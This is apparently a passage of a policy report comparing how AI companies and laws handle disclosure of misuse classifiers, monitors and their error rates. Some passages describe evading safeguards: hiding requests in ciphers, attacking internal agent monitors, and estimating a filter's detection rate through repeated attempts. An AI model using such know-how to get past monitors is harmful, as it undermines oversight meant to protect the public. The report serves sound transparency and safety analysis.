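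The redaction rules apply only to information that a company removes from a document. A company that never puts a detection rate in its transparency report has nothing to redact and does not have to explain the omission. Google's statement in November 2025 that its safeguards "may include" filters would not have required a redaction notice.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers voluntary statements too, so a company that advertised a 95% detection rate for its biology monitor, knowing the real rate was 60%, could be breaking the law. This makes published figures more trustworthy, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to advise against publishing them.

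### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of it matches SB 53, but it words the framework requirement differently. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A framework that only mentions classifiers might not satisfy this requirement, although no one has tested the wording yet.

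The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement it. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask for the results of safeguard tests without a new law.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

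The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises without taking notes or making copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy, so the auditor may learn more about a company's safeguards than the officials who enforce the law.

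The audit tests whether a company has substantially complied with the law's disclosure section, which includes following its own framework. If the framework promises that classifiers will check all traffic for biological threats, the auditor can look for traffic they didn't check. The auditor has little to test if it promises only "appropriate safeguards". The audit therefore gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks, unless customers or regulators press them to be specific.

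### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and companies can meet them by following the voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. The Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

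Companies that sign the code write a framework with a "high-level description" of how they assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must also justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable and outline the safeguards they would need at each level of risk. The assessment should consider the software around a model, which would include its filters.

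The company notifies the Commission's AI Office of this framework and reports the measures it has taken. EU law keeps this information confidential. The public may get only a summary, and the company can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore learn more than the public about the safeguards on public products, whereas California's confidential summaries cover only internal use.

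Regulators also need staff who can evaluate what companies disclose. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that no one there was responsible for following developments in frontier AI.

| | California SB 53 | EU code | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Enforcement from August 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
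| Detail about safeguards | How the company "approaches" them | A "high-level description" | "In detail" | How the company "approaches" them |
| Who sees more than the public | State officials, on internal use and incidents | The AI Office | State officials, on internal use and incidents | State officials, on the same subjects, and an auditor |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours | 72 hours |

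### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its 20-page Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements together. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European code.

It is fairly specific about dangerous capabilities. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for CBRN weapons if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. But the tiers don't specify which safeguards a model needs at each tier. The European code asks for an outline of these safeguards, so OpenAI may have included one in the fuller version.

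The framework's section on safety mitigations is about a page long. It lists "classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations" as monitoring tools that OpenAI uses after launch, partly to find out whether it needs more safeguards. It does not explain what the classifiers look for, which products they cover or how well they work. OpenAI also writes a justification for accepting each model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing it.

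The missing detail matters most for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run a covert political campaign. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may handle this risk better than testing beforehand, so monitoring is its main defense. But the framework doesn't describe the signs of a campaign that OpenAI looks for.

The framework has no marked redactions, probably because it contains nothing close to a secret. OpenAI had already published much more about its biology monitor in the ChatGPT agent system card, months before SB 53 came into force. The framework leaves model-specific results to system cards and other reports, so how much the public learns still depends largely on what OpenAI chooses to put in them.

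### Anthropic's redacted risk reports

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on August 14, 2026, under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy calls for a report every three to six months that describes the safeguards on Anthropic's models and discusses how effective they are. The policy also requires the company to report noteworthy cases in which its practices departed from what it had previously described.

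This is how the public learned that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had been off for its contractors. Most news coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but The Next Web considered the classifier gap the most serious thing in the document. California's incident rules would have required Anthropic to report the gap only if it had led to serious harm.

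In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of these reports. He found a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". He approved on the assumption that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

The policy lets Anthropic redact text to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property or privacy, or withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. Anthropic promises to mark every redaction and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level". A reader might see that a passage about classifiers is incomplete without knowing whether the missing part is a training method or a high error rate. In its February 2026 risk report, which has several sections on monitoring, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including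 its title.

In February, Anthropic described a narrower test for redactions in a related report on sabotage by its models. It removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The state laws don't require companies to weigh the public benefit, so a company may remove a figure that is a trade secret if redaction is necessary to protect it.

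Outsiders have sometimes checked Anthropic's redactions. For its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic showed METR and an internal team all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February report with five redacted passages restored, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

The policy now requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic's leaders or one of its oversight bodies judges that the redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

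### What to publish and what to show only to regulators

The laws require companies to report on their use of AI models for their own sensitive work, such as writing training code or testing other models, but largely leave open what the reports must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines which facts about this use should be public.

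One proposal would have companies publish a general report and give a more detailed private one to regulators or trusted assessors such as METR. The companies would update both whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

| | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few tests, and major differences from public models | Computing power used for internal models, if even a summary would reveal too much |
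| Use | General kinds of task | The exact training systems that models work on, and how independently they work |
| Safeguards | How the company trains models to behave well, and a general account of its monitoring | Details of monitors and classifiers, and weaknesses that tests have found |
| Governance | Rules for employees, in summary | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues would have companies start by reporting four things: which worrying behaviors they monitor for and how they plan to respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, which safeguards they have, and what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. They would let companies set the exact limits of public reporting, at least until the risks are clearer.

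The split in the safeguards row is most useful for public products. A description of how a company trained a model to refuse generally won't reveal a specific weakness, but a description of how a classifier works might. The case for keeping classifier details private is stronger for a public chatbot than for a model used only inside the company, because anyone with an account can use them to plan an attack. Inside the company, the likely attackers are a disloyal employee or the model itself.

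Companies can more safely publish other facts about public products, such as how many accounts they close each year. Users also have a direct interest in these products, unlike a company's internal coding tools, because the filters may block their work and employees may read their conversations.

The private half of the proposal is harder to transfer. In Europe, the AI Office can receive details about safeguards on public products. California has a confidential channel for reporting risks from internal use, but the state would need to extend that channel before companies had to report the error rates of the monitors on their public products.

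Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use the reports as evidence against them. That seems optimistic when a company's case for releasing a model depends on its safeguards. The researchers also warn that companies may examine themselves less closely if they have to publish what they find, which a private report would only partly prevent.

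### Assessors inside the companies

Companies can also let outsiders test the systems directly. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers' findings, which included ways to hide requests in ciphers, helped the companies strengthen their safeguards, according to Charnock and colleagues.

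An assessor working inside a company can answer questions that published documents don't. If Anthropic had invited one to compare its traffic logs with its classifier logs, the assessor might have noticed within days that the contractors' conversations were missing. An assessor could also measure a monitor's detection rate on realistic attacks and publish only the result, which would give the public a figure from someone other than the company.

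Finding flaws doesn't show how many remain, but two teams searching independently could estimate this by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 14, leaving about six. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws first.

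METR has since carried out the first assessment of internal risks across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. A similar assessment of public products could run the same attacks against each company's filters, which would make the results much easier to compare than those from the companies' own tests.

The companies agreed to this access, and they can limit it. Rein tested only a subset of Anthropic's systems. Assessors may also have to keep some findings confidential, which can make a company more open with them but means the public learns less. Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to see documents, but none of the three state laws gives anyone the right to test a company's monitors with attacks and publish how many got through.

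## How the companies compare and why they withhold details

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed that they filter and monitor their models, but each explains different parts of the work.

| | Microsoft (Azure) | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Prompts, answers and each customer's pattern of use | Prompts in context, Gemini's activations and reasoning, stored conversations | Prompts, tool calls, answers, reasoning and account activity | Exchanges in context, Claude's activations, stored conversations |
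| Main purposes | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, jailbreaks, copyright | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, common harms, misconduct by agents | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, violence, misconduct by agents | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child safety, distillation, AI development |
| What can follow a flag | An error or cut-off answer, AI or human review, suspension | An interrupted conversation, human review, a disabled account | A blocked answer, human review, a ban, a report to the authorities | A weaker model's answer, a refusal, human review, a ban |
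| Existence public? | Yes, for general filters; it lists none for biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, though once only after four months of use |
| Method public? | Categories, settings and review steps | Probe designs, but not which products use them | The two-stage biology check, but little on activation classifiers | Classifier training, the cascade and self-assessment |
| Performance public? | No error rates in its filter guides | Error rates for research probes, some tests of Argon's safeguards | A 2025 biology test and a full card for one image classifier | Refusals on live traffic for one system, but no detection rate for Fable 5's biology filter |

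What a company publishes depends a lot on who needs it. Microsoft documents its error codes because its customers need their software to handle blocked prompts. Google's researchers published their probe designs for other researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most about biology, where they had to justify releasing their models. Ordinary users have less bargaining power than any of these groups, and the companies publish very little about how often monitors wrongly flag them.

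The published detection rates aren't comparable across companies. OpenAI's biology monitor caught 84% of dangerous content, Anthropic's self-assessment flagged 78% of harmful conversations, and Google's rolling-mean probe caught 91% of short cyberattack requests. But OpenAI used deliberately hard cases, Anthropic measured agreement with a stronger classifier, and Google tested prompts about a different subject. A fair comparison would require testing every system on the same attacks at the same false positive rate.

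### xAI's filters, from Grok 4 to Grok 4.7

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX and also calls itself SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The card came out in August, and Stein-Perlman complained that xAI still hadn't explained what its filters were.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's input filters as "model-based", which means they are classifiers and not just lists of banned words. It lists what they reject, including requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The weapons filters look for detailed help with the critical steps listed in xAI's risk framework. xAI did not say how it built the filters or how often they were wrong.

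xAI added a little about training in November. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters trained on a mix of synthetic and production data, so some of the examples probably came from real users. The company also used Grok to apply various attacks, presumably to teach the filters to recognize disguised requests.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, is much fuller. It describes a model trained to refuse, system prompts that steer it, and filters that run while it handles requests. But in 2025, xAI wrote that its biological filters ran "across all product surfaces", and in the new card it wrote that they run on "some deployment surfaces", without naming them. Grok 4.6 launched through xAI's API, two coding tools, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several outside gateways. A developer who uses one of these can't tell from the card whether the biological filter is on.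 xAI may have removed filters from some products or just worded the new card more carefully.

The new card reports results only for the model and its safeguards together. Grok 4.6 gave disallowed help in 0.04% of xAI's standard jailbreak tests, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, another set of attacks, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. In *Frontier Mitigations*, the Frontier Model Forum says developers should test safeguards separately to find which part is weak, and together to see how the whole system behaves. Because the card gives no separate figures for the filters, nobody outside xAI can work out how much protection a product loses if it runs without them.

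xAI also compared Grok with its rivals on HackerBench, a cybersecurity test of its own. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use requests, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%. However, xAI decided which requests a model ought to refuse, and its rivals may allow some of them on purpose.

Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless HackerBench tasks. If a test with n harmless tasks produces no refusals, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 100 tasks, that would be 3%. The card doesn't give the number of tasks, so the zero is hard to interpret.

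xAI may prefer light filters. It rates the risk of refusing routine biology work as equal to the risk of helping someone misuse biology. It also promises in the Grok 4.6 card that it will "never silently downgrade" the model, a pledge it made two months after the dispute over Fable 5's silent safeguards. Users would find it hard to check.

Grok 4.7 followed on September 21. Deutscher (2026) writes in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that the company reported record results on HackerBench and on a biology test from LatchBio. Outsiders can assess the LatchBio result more easily because LatchBio publishes its methods and each model's scores.

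### Meta and Amazon

Meta's July 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards without committing the company to a fixed set. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists these examples as fine-tuning, misuse filtering, response protocols, blocking by location or sanctions list, and staged release. Meta has released the weights of some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, so anyone who downloads one of them can run it without Meta's filters.

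Amazon's framework is much more specific about theft than about misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that it contains nearly three pages on security and names encryption standards. For misuse, Amazon listed measures such as refusal training and output monitoring but did not say which apply at each capability level. It did promise to retest models with the safeguards on.

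### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work mainly at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

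| Company | Overall score | Score for treating risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |

The last column covers protection against theft, misuse and loss of control, along with continued testing. On deployment measures alone, which include filters and usage monitoring, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for the highest score, 40%. The other companies scored between 10% and 30%.

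These three companies did best at defining their measures and worse at showing that they would be good enough. No company scored above 25% for evidence that its deployment measures meet their targets, or for having outsiders verify them. None set a numerical target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

Published test results would be more useful if companies set a target in advance. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether OpenAI would have held back ChatGPT agent if its biology monitor had scored 70% instead of 84%. Without a target, a company can decide after the test that almost any result is acceptable.

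The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas. For one part of the index, the institute compared companies' safeguards with the requirements of the European code of practice, without scoring this comparison. It used system cards as well as frameworks, so its entry for OpenAI includes GPT-5's real-time classifiers, account enforcement and safety identifiers. It found no public safety framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A study that scores only published frameworks leaves out such companies, which can make the industry look more open than it is.

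GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, surveys five practices and the evidence for them: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training, monitoring, access control, and tests before release. A company with a weaker monitor isn't necessarily offering a more dangerous product, because it may have restricted who can use the model or removed more dangerous knowledge from it.

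### What a score can miss

Scoring companies' frameworks is a good way to find out what they have promised and whether anyone could later check that they kept those promises. It also makes weakened promises easier to spot, and Stelling and colleagues found several that companies had weakened without a clear explanation. But the scores are poor evidence of how well a filter works.

The scores can be too low for a company that does more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards and research papers, partly to avoid favoring companies that publish a lot, so Google's study of probes and OpenAI's results for its biology monitor earned no credit. This choice also affects the rankings. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind overall, while AI Lab Watch, which considered more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

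The scores can also be too high for a company that breaks its promises. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but launched Grok 4 without a card. Anthropic earned the highest overall score, but readers of its framework couldn't have known that its contractors were using Claude without the biological weapons classifiers. Bengio and colleagues warned that companies follow their frameworks unevenly and that outsiders can't easily verify the commitments.

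Testing the product can fill some of this gap. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Grok's mobile app, website and X account, found that content moderation was failing, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". Yet xAI, Grok's developer, had one of the better scores for identifying risks in Stelling and colleagues' study, because it had published an unusually detailed account of how someone might make a biological or chemical weapon.

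Product tests can also miss monitoring that doesn't change a model's answers. Common Sense Media could see how Grok answered, but not whether xAI had flagged a conversation for later review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is still little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring.

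### Which details could do harm

The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for some details than for others. The middle columns of this table are rough judgments, and the last column gives an example of a company that has published that kind of detail.

| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | Could it be a trade secret? | Could it expose users? | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | Slightly | No | No | All four companies |
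| Which products and subjects it covers | Yes, if it reveals a gap | Rarely | No | OpenAI, for ChatGPT agent |
| Its general design | A little | Sometimes | No | Google's probes |
| Thresholds and training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users wrote the examples | Microsoft, sample texts only |
| Detection rate | A little | No | No | OpenAI's 84% |
| False positive rate | Hardly | No | No | Google, for its research probes |
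| Number of accounts closed | Hardly | No | Only if the number is tiny | Anthropic, for cyber misuse |

### Helping people evade the safeguards

Companies state this reason openly, as Google did for its threat models and OpenAI and Anthropic did for their safeguard reports.

Companies have a strong reason to hide exact rules and known weaknesses, because these details could help attackers. When the UK AI Security Institute's testers attacked ChatGPT agent, they could read OpenAI's policies and its monitors' reasoning. Nobody knows how many of their universal attacks they would have found without this access, but an attacker would surely want it.

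Companies can tell each other about such weaknesses without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and posted an update in February 2026 on how its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This helps the companies fix problems, but the public doesn't learn from it how well any one company is protected.

A company may have good reason to hide even the existence of a monitor for a while. Anthropic did not disclose Claude's self-assessment for about four months, and the investment scammers the system helped catch might have been more careful if they had known about it. But Anthropic had already disclosed that it monitors conversations in other ways, and it evidently decided that self-assessment would remain useful after publication.

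Whether to publish detection rates is harder to decide. An attacker who saw that one company catches 95% of dangerous requests and another catches 60% would know which to try. But attackers can estimate the rate themselves if the filter visibly blocks requests. If it blocks 84% of dangerous requests, 20 attempts would usually give an estimate within about 16 percentage points, although each attempt could get the account banned. A company could make a published rate less useful to attackers by giving a range, or by waiting until it has replaced the classifier.

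Companies also disagree about what is dangerous to reveal. xAI published five concrete steps in developing a biological or chemical weapon, and wrote that its filters target help with the critical steps. Google withheld similar information. xAI also publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, which presumably include the refusal policy given to Grok. The public record doesn't show whether xAI is careless or Google is more cautious than it needs to be.

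### Protecting trade secrets

Anthropic gives this reason for its redactions, and Google gives it for limiting what it shares with governments. The reason is plausible for both, because training data and efficient classifier designs can be expensive to develop.

Publishing a design can also help a competitor. Google's researchers built on Anthropic's work on probes and then published their own designs, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for free. These companies seem to have decided that better safeguards across the industry, or credit for good research, mattered more than secrecy.

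A competitor can't copy a company's system from its error rate. But the company could lose sales if a rival used that rate in advertising, as xAI's comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic shows. This gives companies a commercial reason to withhold bad results, though it has little to do with trade secrets.

### Protecting users' privacy

Anthropic also cites privacy as a reason for redaction. Privacy is a good reason not to publish conversations, or training examples that came from users. For instance, if xAI released the production data it used to train Grok 4.1's filters, it could expose people who had asked about self-harm.

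Companies can usually describe misuse without identifying anyone, and publishing totals is even safer. For example, a report that OpenAI had referred 300 accounts to the police worldwide would not identify anyone, although a report of one referral in a small town might.

Privacy is also a reason to disclose more about the monitoring. Users can't make an informed decision about what to type into a chatbot unless they know who may read it and how long the company keeps it. Microsoft could again state a storage limit on its privacy page without revealing anything about a customer.

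### Avoiding claims that others can check

No company has said it withholds details for fear of being held to a specific claim. Outsiders infer this motive, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for classifiers that detect child abuse images. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that this is part of what makes a framework useful for accountability.

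The companies' wording, including Google's "may include" and xAI's "some deployment surfaces", fits this explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate" for important decisions. The Frontier Model Forum noted in a July 2025 brief that its members' frameworks list general safeguards, such as input and output monitoring, without specifying which ones are well suited to biological risks.

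xAI's framework went through a more suspicious change. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason, but the company avoided having to explain why it had released a model that was over its own limit.

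Google said it left specific security measures out of its framework because it expected them to "evolve substantially". That is a good reason to avoid specifics in a promise about future models, since a company may have a better classifier in a year. But it doesn't justify vagueness in a model card, which can describe the safeguards in use on a particular date.

The legal risk is probably smaller than the risk to a company's reputation. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. The Next Web put Anthropic's lapse with its contractors in a headline, and a company that hid a similar gap would have avoided the story. But outside experts praised OpenAI for releasing its image classifier's card, even though the card revealed a poor result for Black children.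 Companies that admit errors may get some credit as well as criticism.

### Having no duty to publish

Another inferred reason is the lack of a legal duty, though this better explains why companies can withhold details than why they choose to. xAI could launch Grok 4 without a card because no law required one at the time. After California's law took effect in January 2026, xAI published several cards, including its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). But it had also published one for Grok 4.1 two months before the law took effect, so the law can't be the only reason it publishes them.

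Customers' needs can lead a company to disclose details even without a law, as they did for Microsoft's filters. When neither customers nor the law require disclosure, a company that publishes a bad error rate takes a risk that its competitors avoid by publishing nothing. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international report reached a related conclusion, that AI companies' economic incentives hinder transparency. A rule that made every company publish the same types of figures would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing them, although companies with worse safeguards would still have reason to oppose it.
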